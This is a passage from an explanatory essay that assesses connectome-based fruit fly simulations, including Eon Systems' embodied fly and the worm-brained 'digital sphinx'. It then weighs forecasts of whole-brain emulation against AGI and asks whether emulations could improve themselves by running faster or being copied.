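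The failures follow from what the model leaves out. Many neurons in a living brain are always active, but in the model no neuron fires unless it is stimulated. Inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect, so the model missed a cell type called Phantom, which probably triggers feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model also missed the role of a type called Usnea. When the team blocked a gene that cells need to make neuropeptides (small signalling proteins) in Usnea, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. This suggests that Usnea works through neuropeptides, which the model does not include. Shiu and colleagues expect poor results wherever such signalling is common, and give the worm as an example.

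Even the strongest sugar stimulus activated under 0.4% of the model's neurons. The experiments tested short routes from a sense organ to a movement, in circuits that biologists already understood well. They didn't test whether the model could remember a smell or choose between two foods.

### The 95% figure

News reports often credit this model with 95% accuracy. Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the company Eon Systems, wrote in a text reposted by Human Progress that the model "predicted motor behavior" with that accuracy. Shiu and colleagues don't report 95% accuracy for behaviour. The closest match is a test in which they activated 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. They then did the same in the model.

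| | Lifted in living flies | Did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a lift | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no lift | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But 92 of the types don't lift the proboscis, so answering "no lift" every time would have been right for 87% of them. It is fairer to say that the model found 10 of the 14 types that lift the proboscis and wrongly included one other. This is a good result for a model with one free parameter, but it only covers whether one movement occurs.

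Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91% were correct. Without those from this test, 84% were correct, or about 49 out of 58.

### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked around a sandpit, stopped to clean its antennae and found food, while dots representing its brain flickered beside it. According to Futurism, Wissner-Gross called it the first whole-brain emulation in a body to produce multiple behaviours. Andregg (2026), the company's chief executive, went further in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, describing "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". The 91% figure matches the share of correct predictions from the model of Shiu and colleagues, which had no body.

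Two days later the company explained how the fly works. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the program repeats four steps:

1. Something happens in the virtual world. The fly's leg touches sugar, for example, or dust collects on its antennae. The program activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model of Shiu and colleagues runs for 15 milliseconds.
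3. The program reads the activity of a few neurons and converts it into simple commands, such as "turn left" or "groom".
4. Controllers in the body carry out the commands for 15 milliseconds. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses.

The body is NeuroMechFly, an existing model with 87 joints, based on X-ray scans of a real fly. Its controllers learned by imitation, meaning that their developers trained them to copy how real flies move. (The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* instead describes Eon's training method as deep reinforcement learning. The two descriptions may be compatible, since developers often use reinforcement learning to train a controller to imitate.)

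Most of the neurons that the program reads are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body.

| Behaviour | What triggers or guides it | Neurons the program reads |
|---|---|---|
| Walking forward | Activity in the brain model | oDN1 |
| Turning | Taste cues | DNa01 and DNa02 |
| Cleaning the antennae | Virtual dust | Antennal descending neurons |
| Feeding | Sugar on the legs or proboscis | MN9, a motor neuron |

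A real fly has about 1,300 descending neurons, according to *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, a 2026 study of a combined map of the brain and nerve cord. The nerve cord, which has an estimated 15,000 to 20,000 neurons, turns their signals into coordinated steps, but Eon's fly simulates none of it. The 15-millisecond time step also makes each reading rough, because a neuron firing 100 times a second produces only one or two spikes in that time. Eon Systems accept that the time step may be too slow for some behaviours.

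*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critical essay from the same month, compares the demonstration with a short script: if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise walk forward. This script would produce a very similar video if it were connected to the same controllers. The developers of NeuroMechFly had already published a video of their fly finding its way around a virtual world without using a connectome.

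Eon lists many limitations of its simulated fly. A team member set by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. Eon calls the visual activity in the video "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does. Plasticity, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, and the company warns against treating the fly as proof that structure alone can reproduce an animal's full range of behaviour. Andregg also acknowledged that his team couldn't trace the real motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body.

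These admissions are hard to reconcile with the word "upload", which implies that the simulated fly is in some sense the original animal. Andregg told The Verge that he doesn't think of uploading as all or nothing. On that view, the bodiless 2024 model and any earlier model that used real wiring were also partial uploads. Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, told The Transmitter that it is fair to say the fly isn't a full copy, and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model".

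Eon's fly joins two models. The brain model copies the real connections, although its neurons differ from one another only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons. The movement model is a simulation in the strict sense, because it reproduces how a fly walks without copying the circuits responsible. Joining the two in a working loop was useful engineering, but the evidence that the brain model is right still comes almost entirely from the 2024 experiments.

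### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues posted a preprint about what they called a digital sphinx, which has a fly's body and a simulated worm's nervous system. The journal eLife published a reviewed version in August 2026.

The virtual fly's body sends sensory signals to the simulated worm connectome, and activity spreads through it to the worm's motor neurons. Worms have no legs, so an artificial neural network converts that activity into commands for the fly's leg muscles. After the team trained this network by deep reinforcement learning, the virtual fly walked realistically.

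The trained network must have learned how to coordinate the fly's six legs, because nothing in a worm's wiring could explain that. It used the worm's neurons only as a source of varied signals. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory who wasn't involved in the work, told The Transmitter that even 300 neurons provide enough variety for deep learning to find something it can map onto leg movements.

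When a connectome drives a body through a trained network, realistic walking isn't evidence that the connectome is right. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus, the Virginia laboratory that led the male fly map, suspects that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in Eon's way might walk too. When The Decoder published *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, outsiders couldn't easily check this because Eon hadn't released the code that connected its brain model to the body. It had released the code for the brain model, which was largely the published one.

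The sphinx removes the support that the video seemed to add, but it doesn't show that the wiring in Eon's fly does nothing. Eon's brain model mostly selects between walking, turning, grooming and feeding, and the walking controllers are separate from it. The routes for feeding and grooming had already passed tests in living flies.

(Brunton's group had some history with the company. Eon approached her and a colleague in early 2025 about working together, but nothing came of it. She started the sphinx project in December, before Eon's video, and hurried to finish the preprint after it came out.)

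### How to test whether the wiring matters

The sphinx suggests a simple control. Suppose a team has joined a brain model to a virtual body and trained an interface until the body walks well. They can then repeat the whole procedure with the wrong wiring, giving the new interface exactly as much training, and compare the scores:

contribution of the wiring = score with the real map − score with the wrong map

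If the difference is close to zero, the interface accounts for the result. The interface must be retrained for each brain. One trained on the real map would probably fail with any other brain simply because it was fitted to the first one.

The choice of wrong map also matters. Shuffling every connection strength, as Shiu and colleagues did, can produce a network in which activity dies out or spreads everywhere. Such a network would fail whether or not the specific connections matter. A stricter control keeps the number of connections each neuron sends and receives but swaps the partners. If the real map still performs better, the specific pairing of neurons matters. Using another animal's map, as in the sphinx, tests whether any reasonably brain-like network would work.

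A high score can also come from a task that is too easy. Almost any set of signals might be enough to keep a virtual fly walking in a straight line on flat ground. Researchers can test a model more thoroughly by disturbing single neurons, because this gives many separate predictions, each of which could be wrong. They silence one neuron in the model to predict the change in behaviour, then silence the same neuron in living flies. The sphinx can't be tested this way, because its neurons are a worm's and have no counterparts in the fly.

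A real test would silence a neuron several steps upstream that the programmers had not connected to a control by hand. Activating DNa02 in Eon's fly is not such a test, because it makes the body turn only as a result of a team member having assigned DNa02 to steering. Shiu and colleagues ran this kind of test in their antennal grooming experiment, where they predicted how a neuron in the middle of the circuit would respond and then recorded it.

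Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* similarly calls for the field to agree on how to define and measure success for each kind of emulation.

### Flies that play video games

In September 2026 the finished map of the male fly's nervous system prompted many demonstrations. Within days programmers had connected it to Doom, Super Mario 64, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Others made simulated flies solve a Rubik's Cube or dance to "YMCA". Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026) reported that one developer, who got a fly to parallel park after hundreds of failed attempts, described the aim as finding "the dumbest thing we can make it do".

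The Doom project, by the software engineer Alex Wormuth, uses more of the fly's biology than most. It converts the brightness of each frame into signals for 3,335 light-sensing neurons, and the colour into signals for another 811, according to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026). Activity spreads through the simulated nervous system, and the program translates the result into turning, moving and shooting. When the character takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons called PPL101, Wormuth explained in a post quoted in Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026). In real flies these cells signal punishment. Their activity changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections in the mushroom body, where flies store learned associations, according to PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*.

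This fly is therefore not a frozen model, but it doesn't seem to have learned the game. After thousands of rounds, it still couldn't survive. Wormuth said it had killed an enemy but probably hadn't learned that it needed to. An earlier version also failed simple conditioning tests, in which an animal learns to associate a signal with something unpleasant. Mario did no better and repeatedly jumped into a wall.

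These failures are weak evidence against the map. Real flies don't play Doom, and Wormuth invented the link between the fly's neurons and the game's controls. The failed conditioning test is more informative, because real flies easily pass such tests. Something in the model's neurons, learning rule or inputs must be wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

A demonstration in which the fly plays well needs more careful checking. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose source code he could find and concluded that most don't show a complete loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly's developer acknowledged that it had been overtrained on one song and couldn't play others. It also makes little use of what it sees. One could check this by blanking the screen, since a fly that still hit most of the notes would be repeating a memorised sequence.

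Some of the other projects train a flexible program on top of the connectome, as in the sphinx. Others use backpropagation to adjust the connectome's connection strengths until the fly performs the task. The model then keeps the fly's pattern of connections but not their measured strengths, and it might play just as well with random connections. Mineault says the connectome is "beside the point" in both cases.

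These projects can be fun without passing the wiring test, and few of their creators claimed any scientific result. But a programmer who wanted to make a claim could easily run the test, because the map is public and shuffling it takes a few lines of code.

### A model with real muscles

Until recently, anyone connecting a fly's brain to a body had to invent part of the connection because the maps stopped at the edge of the nervous system. In The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*, Harvard neurobiologist Rachel Wilson compared the earlier maps to "a brain in a vat". Researchers have since begun matching neurons in the nerve cord to particular muscles and sense organs.

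At the Society for Neuroscience's meeting in Washington in November 2026, Mason McGill and colleagues at Janelia presented the most complete attempt so far. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a report for the newspaper China Science Daily, describes the design. The team used high-resolution images to reconstruct the fly's body and the way it moves. They then connected each of its 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and also connected thousands of bristles and other sensors that send signals back. This fly sends signals to individual muscles through a modelled nerve cord, whereas Eon's passes a command to a ready-made walking controller.

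The model still involves machine learning, so good walking alone would prove little. But the team also found that when they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, a group of descending neurons became active in a pattern similar to the one recorded in living flies making the same movements. When they activated those neurons while the virtual fly was walking forward, it turned. This kind of perturbation can't usefully be done to the sphinx.

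Some of the same researchers had already used this approach in 2024, when they worked with a group in Tübingen to model 64 cell types in the fly's visual system. They took the wiring from the map and set 734 other values by training the model to detect motion in videos. The activity of the model's neurons matched recordings from real flies across dozens of experiments, although the researchers hadn't trained it to match them. Training doesn't invalidate a connectome model as long as the model is tested on something that the training didn't directly reward.

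The strength of the new result depends partly on whether the training used recordings of those descending neurons, and on how a version with swapped connections would perform. If the swapped version turned just as well but its neurons behaved unlike a fly's, that would still favour the real wiring as an explanation of what happens inside the animal. If both versions matched the recordings, the match would be much weaker evidence for the real wiring.

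The work has not yet been peer reviewed. Helen Yang, a neuroscientist at Oregon Health & Science University, called the method very promising and said she was looking forward to trying the model once the team releases it. She helped build the brain map that the model uses, so she isn't a complete outsider, but the model needs researchers to try to find where it fails.

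## Could brain research produce AGI before a full emulation?

Brain research could in principle produce AGI before a full emulation, because an AGI doesn't have to be a copy of anyone. Brain-inspired AI uses principles or data from neuroscience without copying a particular brain. For example, a team might work out how the brain learns and write a program that learns the same way, or record an animal's neurons and train a network to reproduce their activity. Neither approach needs a map of a human brain.

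### Copying the learning method instead of the brain

About thirty neurons in a lobster produce the rhythm that moves its stomach. Biologists have the full wiring diagram and have studied these neurons for decades, but they still can't fully explain how the rhythm arises. A programmer who needed a rhythm could write one in a single line of code. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses this example in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020) to separate what a circuit does from how it does it. (He takes it from a book by the science historian Matthew Cobb and says he hasn't checked the details.)

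Byrnes expects the way a brain circuit works to be messy, because evolution exploits any physical effect that helps. In 1996, for example, Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit of 37 logic gates that worked partly through stray electrical effects and ran differently on supposedly identical chips. Byrnes argues that the useful part of what a brain circuit does should be much simpler, because it has to exploit some regularity in the animal's world. People should be able to identify that regularity and write ordinary code to exploit it.

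He is most confident about the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he sees as a fairly uniform system that learns patterns, predicts what comes next and chooses actions that bring rewards. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where evolution may have built in reactions that have no simple explanation. He therefore thinks the main principles of human intelligence may be easier to understand than a worm with 100 neurons. Researchers know which human abilities they want to explain, but any detail of the worm might be an accident or an adaptation to something that happens once in five generations.

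Learning is central to this argument because an emulation of an adult needs the brain's wiring, whereas an AGI might need only the brain's learning algorithms and plenty of experience. *The case for Claude and ChatGPT having subjective experiences* quotes Byrnes's estimate that over 90% of the brain by volume exists only to run algorithms that learn from scratch. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that an adult's wiring takes up about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, allowing 100 bits for each synapse. The human genome, which contains the instructions for building the brain, has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, or 6.2 × 10⁹ bits. The wiring therefore holds nearly three million times as much information as the genome.

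A short recipe can still be hard to find. Byrnes mentions tiny computer programs that nobody can prove will ever stop. The lobster example also makes the task look easier than it is, because everyone already knows that the circuit's function is to make a rhythm. Nobody has an equally clear description of what a patch of cortex does when someone follows an argument. Byrnes calls his view a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" and acknowledges that many neuroscientists expect understanding the brain to take centuries. He thinks they mean explaining every mechanism, which he agrees could take that long.

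Another objection is that copying the cortex may not be enough. *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"*, a post from the software research company Galois, suggests that AI researchers overrate the cortex, perhaps because its regular layers resemble their own networks. Byrnes partly agrees. He thinks the cortex needs signals from older parts of the brain to direct its learning, for example by marking human speech as worth attending to. A team that copied only the cortex's method would have to supply a substitute for those signals.

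### Whether understanding has to come first

Even if Byrnes is right that the learning method is simple, emulation could still come first if copying a brain required no understanding of it. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), he argues that it would require a lot. One of his examples is the group of neurons that release the hormone oxytocin while a mother suckles her young, firing together in a burst every few minutes. Researchers took about twenty years to explain how they do this, partly because no synapses or electrical junctions linked the cells. In a working model from 2008, the cells released chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals.

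Those researchers knew what behaviour they were trying to reproduce. Someone assembling a whole brain from measured cells often wouldn't know what behaviour to expect, so they couldn't tell whether a missing burst was a fault. Other neurons respond to events hours apart. A rat that feels sick a few hours after tasting something new learns to avoid the taste, through chemical changes in its neurons that last three to eight hours. An experimenter who assumed only the last few seconds mattered would find the data baffling.

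The economist Robin Hanson takes the opposite view in *The Age of Em*, which Byrnes quotes. He argues that brains evolved to process signals reliably, so the parts that carry signals should be fairly well insulated from everything else in the cell. He points to artificial ears, which work without copying most of the biology they replace. His argument is reasonable for the senses, where engineers know what signal the nerve needs, but weaker for slow learning and mood, where unexpected chemistry seems to matter most. The fly model of Shiu and colleagues fits this pattern, since it predicted quick reflexes well but missed a cell type that appears to work through neuropeptides.

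Investors have started to fund AI research based on how the brain works. Flourish, a company founded by Thomas Reardon, raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). It wants to build AI that uses far less power than language models. Its scientists are studying cortical columns, small repeating blocks of cortex, for algorithms that would run on ordinary chips, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим*, which cites an article in Wired. They are also designing a memory system modelled on the hippocampus so that a model can keep learning while people use it. The company aims to build a full counterpart of the human brain within seven to ten years, but it has not yet published a system that others can test.

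### Training a network on neural recordings

A commenter on Byrnes's 2023 post proposed skipping most of the neuroscience. Researchers would keep mice in a laboratory full of cameras and sensors, record their sensory input and behavior, and train an artificial network until a virtual mouse behaved like the real ones. This is distillation, a standard AI technique in which one network learns by imitating the outputs of another system.

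Researchers have done something similar for part of the mouse brain. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a network trained on about 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching natural videos. The team used calcium imaging to record tens of thousands of neurons in the visual cortex. The network receives the video, along with the mouse's eye movements, pupil size and running, and predicts how active each neuron will be. Most of the network is shared between animals, so for a new mouse the team only fits a small final stage to each neuron, which takes much less data than training a whole new network.

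The team then tested the model on kinds of stimuli it had not been trained on, including patterns of moving dots and visual noise, and it also predicted the neurons' responses to these well. This is much stronger evidence than a good score on more natural video, because a model that had only learned the regularities of natural scenes should have failed. The values fitted to each neuron also helped to predict its anatomical cell type, although the model was trained without anatomical data.

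The model is still a simulation in the strict sense. Its internal units don't stand for particular cells, and the modelled neurons don't send signals to one another. Deleting one modelled neuron leaves the predictions for all the others unchanged, which wouldn't happen in a mouse. The model was trained on calcium signals, so it doesn't predict individual spikes. It covers several visual areas and doesn't learn from what it is shown. It takes the mouse's movements as an input instead of producing them, so it can't carry out behaviour such as finding food. It would be useful for planning experiments on vision.

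There is also no obvious path from this model to AGI. Training on recordings teaches a network to respond as the mouse does, so even a perfect result would only reproduce the responses of a mouse's visual cortex. A human version would need human data, and nobody can record most of a person's neurons individually. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that a Stanford initiative still plans to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data that its scientists will collect over five years. The article also reports doubts about whether the twin would be feasible or useful. The Stanford model will have to learn from signals much coarser or sparser than those in the mouse study.

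*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that partial models might also help AI, because emulation researchers will learn to reproduce many pieces of the brain long before they can reproduce all of it, and AI developers will use whatever works. One such piece could be an accurate long-term model of a single neuron. Where measurements are missing, a team may train the missing parts so that the whole system performs well. But many mechanisms can do the same job, and training is more likely to find one of the others than the one a human brain uses. The result might act like a person for thirty seconds and then drift away from human behavior while becoming more capable.

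That seems plausible as a description of the pressures on a project, but there is little evidence for it as a forecast yet, since none of the worm and fly models has noticeably improved AI. The argument's author also thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce such pieces soon, and worries mainly about projects that aim directly at emulation.

### What neuroscience has given AI so far

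AI's basic unit, the artificial neuron, came from neuroscience. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described it as a simple logical switch. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), Cobb called their framework "complete rubbish" as an account of real nervous systems. It was still a good enough starting point for engineers, who care more about whether an idea works than whether it is true of brains.

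Brain research more clearly influenced the convolutional network, which made computers good at recognising images. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge at one place and angle, and other cells that respond to the same edge across a range of places. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network that alternated layers modelled on these two types of cell. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a related network to read handwritten digits.

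The network slides one small filter across the picture. A filter of 5 by 5 pixels has 25 weights, however big the picture is. Connecting every pixel of a 100-by-100 image to every unit in a layer of the same size would take 100 million weights. The layered arrangement came from research on the cat's visual cortex, but engineers added the weight sharing as a shortcut. The brain has no known way of keeping distant synapses identical.

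AI later helped neuroscience in return. From 2014, researchers found that neural networks trained only to recognise objects predicted the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. Paul Middlebrooks, who hosts a podcast for The Transmitter (2025), says these early models helped get him interested in using AI to study brains.

Reinforcement learning has an even more tangled history. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto drew on psychologists' studies of animal conditioning to develop temporal-difference learning. The program keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward lies ahead, and corrects it using the error

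δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward just received and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a light always comes before a drop of juice worth 1, and γ is 1. At first the animal expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1. After training, the light raises the expected reward from 0 to 1, so the error of 1 now comes with the light. The juice produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0. If the juice fails to arrive, the error is −1.

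Wolfram Schultz had found that dopamine neurons in monkeys behaved in much the same way. They fired when the monkeys got unexpected juice. After training, they fired at the cue that predicted the juice instead, and they paused when the juice didn't come. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that these neurons signal δ. An algorithm inspired by animal behaviour had explained recordings that had puzzled neuroscientists. An AI algorithm helped explain brain data again in 2020, when researchers at DeepMind and Harvard reported that some dopamine neurons in mice seem to make more optimistic predictions than others, as in an algorithm that AI researchers had published in 2017.

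Both cases fit Byrnes's argument that engineers can use an idea from the brain without copying its cells, and neither required a connectome. They give less reason to expect quick results. Convolutional networks took over image recognition in 2012, about fifty years after the experiments on cats, and only once fast chips and large collections of labelled pictures were available. Much of AI's recent progress has come from bigger networks, more data and better training methods, with little new input from neuroscience. If AGI arrives before emulation, progress of this kind will probably be the reason, whether or not Flourish finds what it is looking for.

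### Forecasts for emulation and for AGI

In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons expects a well-validated model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, within three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

He calls these figures optimistic and says they could easily be off by ten years for the mouse and by 20 to 50 for the human. A human emulation might therefore arrive as late as the 2090s. He also assumes that software will take over nearly all proofreading, and that researchers will learn to infer how a neuron behaves from its structure and molecules. He calls the second assumption speculative. Optimistic forecasts in this field have failed before, including Markram's in 2009.

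Schons has in mind a generic emulation, built from data pooled from many brains, that would not preserve anyone's personality. djbinder, who wrote the memo, thinks Schons also means a frozen model, but this is doubtful because Schons lists plasticity among the things any viable emulation must include.

Forecasts for AGI vary much more in what they forecast. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gives the slowest timelines. (Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of prediction.) The fastest include those in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, and those on the forecasting site Metaculus, whose figures below date from July 2026.

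| Forecast | What has to exist | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov Press, mouse | A first convincing mouse emulation | 2030s |
| Asimov Press, human | A generic human emulation | Late 2040s, if things go well |
| AI Futures Project | AI that could replace all the programmers at a company building AGI | Around the end of this decade |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system that passes a chat test, a language test and a school maths exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
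| Metaculus, first general AI | One system that passes a harder chat test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The AI Futures forecasters rely on the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish, measured by how long a skilled person would need. They estimate that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, or grows six- to eightfold in a year. Most of the tasks behind that trend involve software and have answers that are easy to check, so the trend may be a less reliable guide to other work.

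The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Their median estimate of the chance of that was 80%, which implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). The superforecasters' median date was 2047. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its typical expert is substantially underestimating progress.

djbinder writes that there is "essentially no overlap" between the dates for emulation and for AGI, having guessed that AGI will probably arrive within five to ten years. Readers who trust the institute's experts shouldn't accept that, because Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation falls slightly before theirs for AGI. But the two milestones are very different in difficulty. An emulated bookkeeper would fall far short of the experts' standard, which no single human meets. A machine that could merely do what she does should come earlier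 than 2050, even on the experts' view. Comparing like with like, AGI is the better bet to arrive first, though the slow forecasts leave emulation a real chance.

### The year or more between AGI and emulation

The arrival dates of AGI and whole-brain emulation aren't independent, because an AGI could work on emulation. Schons doubts that AI will speed up emulation research enormously, since the research involves dozens of interdependent steps, many of them limited by chemistry. If half of a twenty-year project is physical work, the project would still take ten years with infinitely fast software.

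djbinder makes the same point for a world in which AGI arrives tomorrow, and estimates three stages:

1. Learning the rules by which neurons change takes 3 to 12 months. The cells for each round of experiments need one to three months to mature, and there would be at least two rounds.
2. Scanning a mouse brain, emulating it and checking its behaviour takes 2 to 4 months.
3. Preparing, scanning and reconstructing a human brain takes 2 to 4 months.

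The stages mostly have to happen in that order, because testing a mouse model requires rules for its neurons, and nobody would want to destroy a human brain before the method had worked on a mouse. Together they take 7 to 20 months, which is the basis for the claim of at least about a year.

The lower end requires almost everything to go right, so several years seems more likely than one. djbinder assumes a superintelligent AI that removes every obstacle except the physical ones. An AGI only as good as human scientists would leave many others. By the memo's estimate, a one-year scan needs 16,000 microscopes, so finishing in two to four months would take 48,000 to 96,000, and somebody would have to build them during the earlier stages. To check slow plasticity, such as whether an emulated mouse learns normally over six months, researchers also need six months of data from living mice, which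 is longer than djbinder allows for the whole mouse stage.

A long halt in AI development could allow emulation to arrive before AGI. On Schons's optimistic figures, the halt would have to last more than twenty years, and its rules would be hard to write. They would have to permit the AI that traces neurons, or emulation would slow down too. They would also have to stop people from using the emulation researchers' discoveries to build an AGI. Byrnes thinks that if emulation requires understanding the brain, and the results become public, a period with emulations but no other brain-like AGI would last a couple of years at most.

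Emulation could also come first if it attracted as much money as AI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades. That must be a narrow count, since the American government's BRAIN Initiative alone received $680 million in 2023. Spending on AI is now hundreds of billions of dollars a year. djbinder agrees that similar sums would bring emulation forward meaningfully, but thinks nobody will spend them before AGI arrives. That much money would buy the microscopes and the proofreading, and could pay for many approaches to the learning rules at once, but each batch of neurons would still need one to three months to grow.

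## Could an emulation improve itself?

A faithful human emulation would be about as intelligent as the person it copied. To improve itself beyond human control, it would need some way to keep becoming more capable.

The best-known argument that machines would improve themselves comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. People now call this recursive self-improvement. But Good's machine starts far above human level. An emulation of an ordinary person wouldn't, and most people can't design an intelligent machine of any kind.

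### Extendible methods

Chalmers dealt with this gap by adding the condition that the first human-level AI come from an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve and whose improved version yields more intelligent systems. A somewhat better version of that method should then produce an AI above human level. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since, in Chalmers's example, better sex doesn't produce cleverer babies.

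Copying a brain has the same problem. A sharper scan or a more accurate neuron model makes the copy more like the original, and a perfect copy leaves nothing to improve. By contrast, developers have repeatedly made neural networks more capable by training them with more parameters, data and computing power, and there is no obvious reason for that to stop at human level. In a talk reported in The New Atlantis, Chalmers named simulated evolution as the most plausible route.

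Prinz (2013), a critic, summarises the argument as relying on brain emulation for its first step, that there will be AI, and on an extendible method for its second, that there will then be something better. Emulation can't support both steps unless it is extendible. Chalmers's solution is that the emulations could look for another method. If they ran fast or in large numbers, they might invent an extendible kind of AI sooner than people would.

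### Running it faster

To run an emulation at N times real time, the computer has to finish each 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time in 100/N microseconds, including the messages between chips. djbinder's central estimate is that each emulation needs 20,000 H100s to hold its synapses in memory, after many of the weak ones are deleted. Each chip then handles 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them.

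At 5 times real time, a step lasts 20 microseconds. The neuron arithmetic takes about 11 of those, which leaves about 9 for communication and synapses. At 10 times real time, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short for the neuron arithmetic alone. Even running at 5 times real time requires storing numbers at half precision, because at ordinary precision the arithmetic would take about 22 microseconds.

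Adding chips would speed up the emulation, but only to a point. At 10 times real time, each step lasts 10 microseconds. With 40,000 chips, the arithmetic takes 5.5 of those, so this speed is possible if the communication fits into the other 4.5. The machine costs twice as much per hour as one running at 5 times real time, but it does twice as much thinking, so an hour of thought costs the same. At 100 times real time, a step lasts one microsecond, which is about how long a message takes to cross the network and come back, and adding chips can't shorten that trip.

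Simpler neurons would help more. An integrate-and-fire neuron needs at most 1/86 of the arithmetic, which would cut the 11 microseconds to about 0.13. The speed limit would then depend almost entirely on communication. This assumes that a brain made of such simple neurons would still think like a person.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines a typical emulation running about a thousand times faster than a human, assuming much better hardware. Each step of the emulation would then last a tenth of a microsecond. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, so today's data centres are too big to run it at that speed.

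At 5 times real time, the emulation gets a year's thinking done in 73 days. This is useful, because people write better books when they have five years instead of one. But the extra time doesn't necessarily lead to ideas that the original could never have had. The writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. The rest of the world also doesn't speed up, so for an emulated biologist at this speed, a month spent waiting for cells to grow would feel like five months.

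### Making copies

Raising and training a person takes about two decades. Kaj Sotala points out in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) that a digital mind can be copied in the time it takes to transfer the file, if there is hardware to run the copy.

The hardware is expensive. At $2 per chip per hour, a 20,000-chip emulation costs $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year if run continuously. djbinder assumes a world stock of 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. One per cent of that, 400,000 chips, could run 20 copies. At 5 times real time, they could do the work of 100 people for $8,000 per person-hour, compared with about $200 for a senior professional.

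These results depend heavily on how many chips a copy needs.

| Model | H100s per copy | Cost per hour | Copies on 400,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synapses deleted | 44,000–62,500 | $88,000–$125,000 | 6–9 |
| djbinder's central case | 20,000 | $40,000 | 20 |
| About 71% of synapses deleted | 10,000 | $20,000 | 40 |
| As cheap as a $200-an-hour professional | 100 | $200 | 4,000 |
| Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, counting arithmetic only | 15 | $30 | About 26,700 |

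An emulation running in real time would therefore have to become 200 times cheaper to compete with the person it copies. The last row may not describe an emulation, since Carlsmith's figure allows for a program that works very differently from a brain.

Falling hardware prices could matter as much as better models. In *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity*, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg (2010) argue that it matters whether hardware or software is the last obstacle. If it is hardware, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, and their numbers will grow gradually as chips improve. If it is software, chips will have kept getting cheaper in the meantime, so the first working emulation could be copied many times almost at once.

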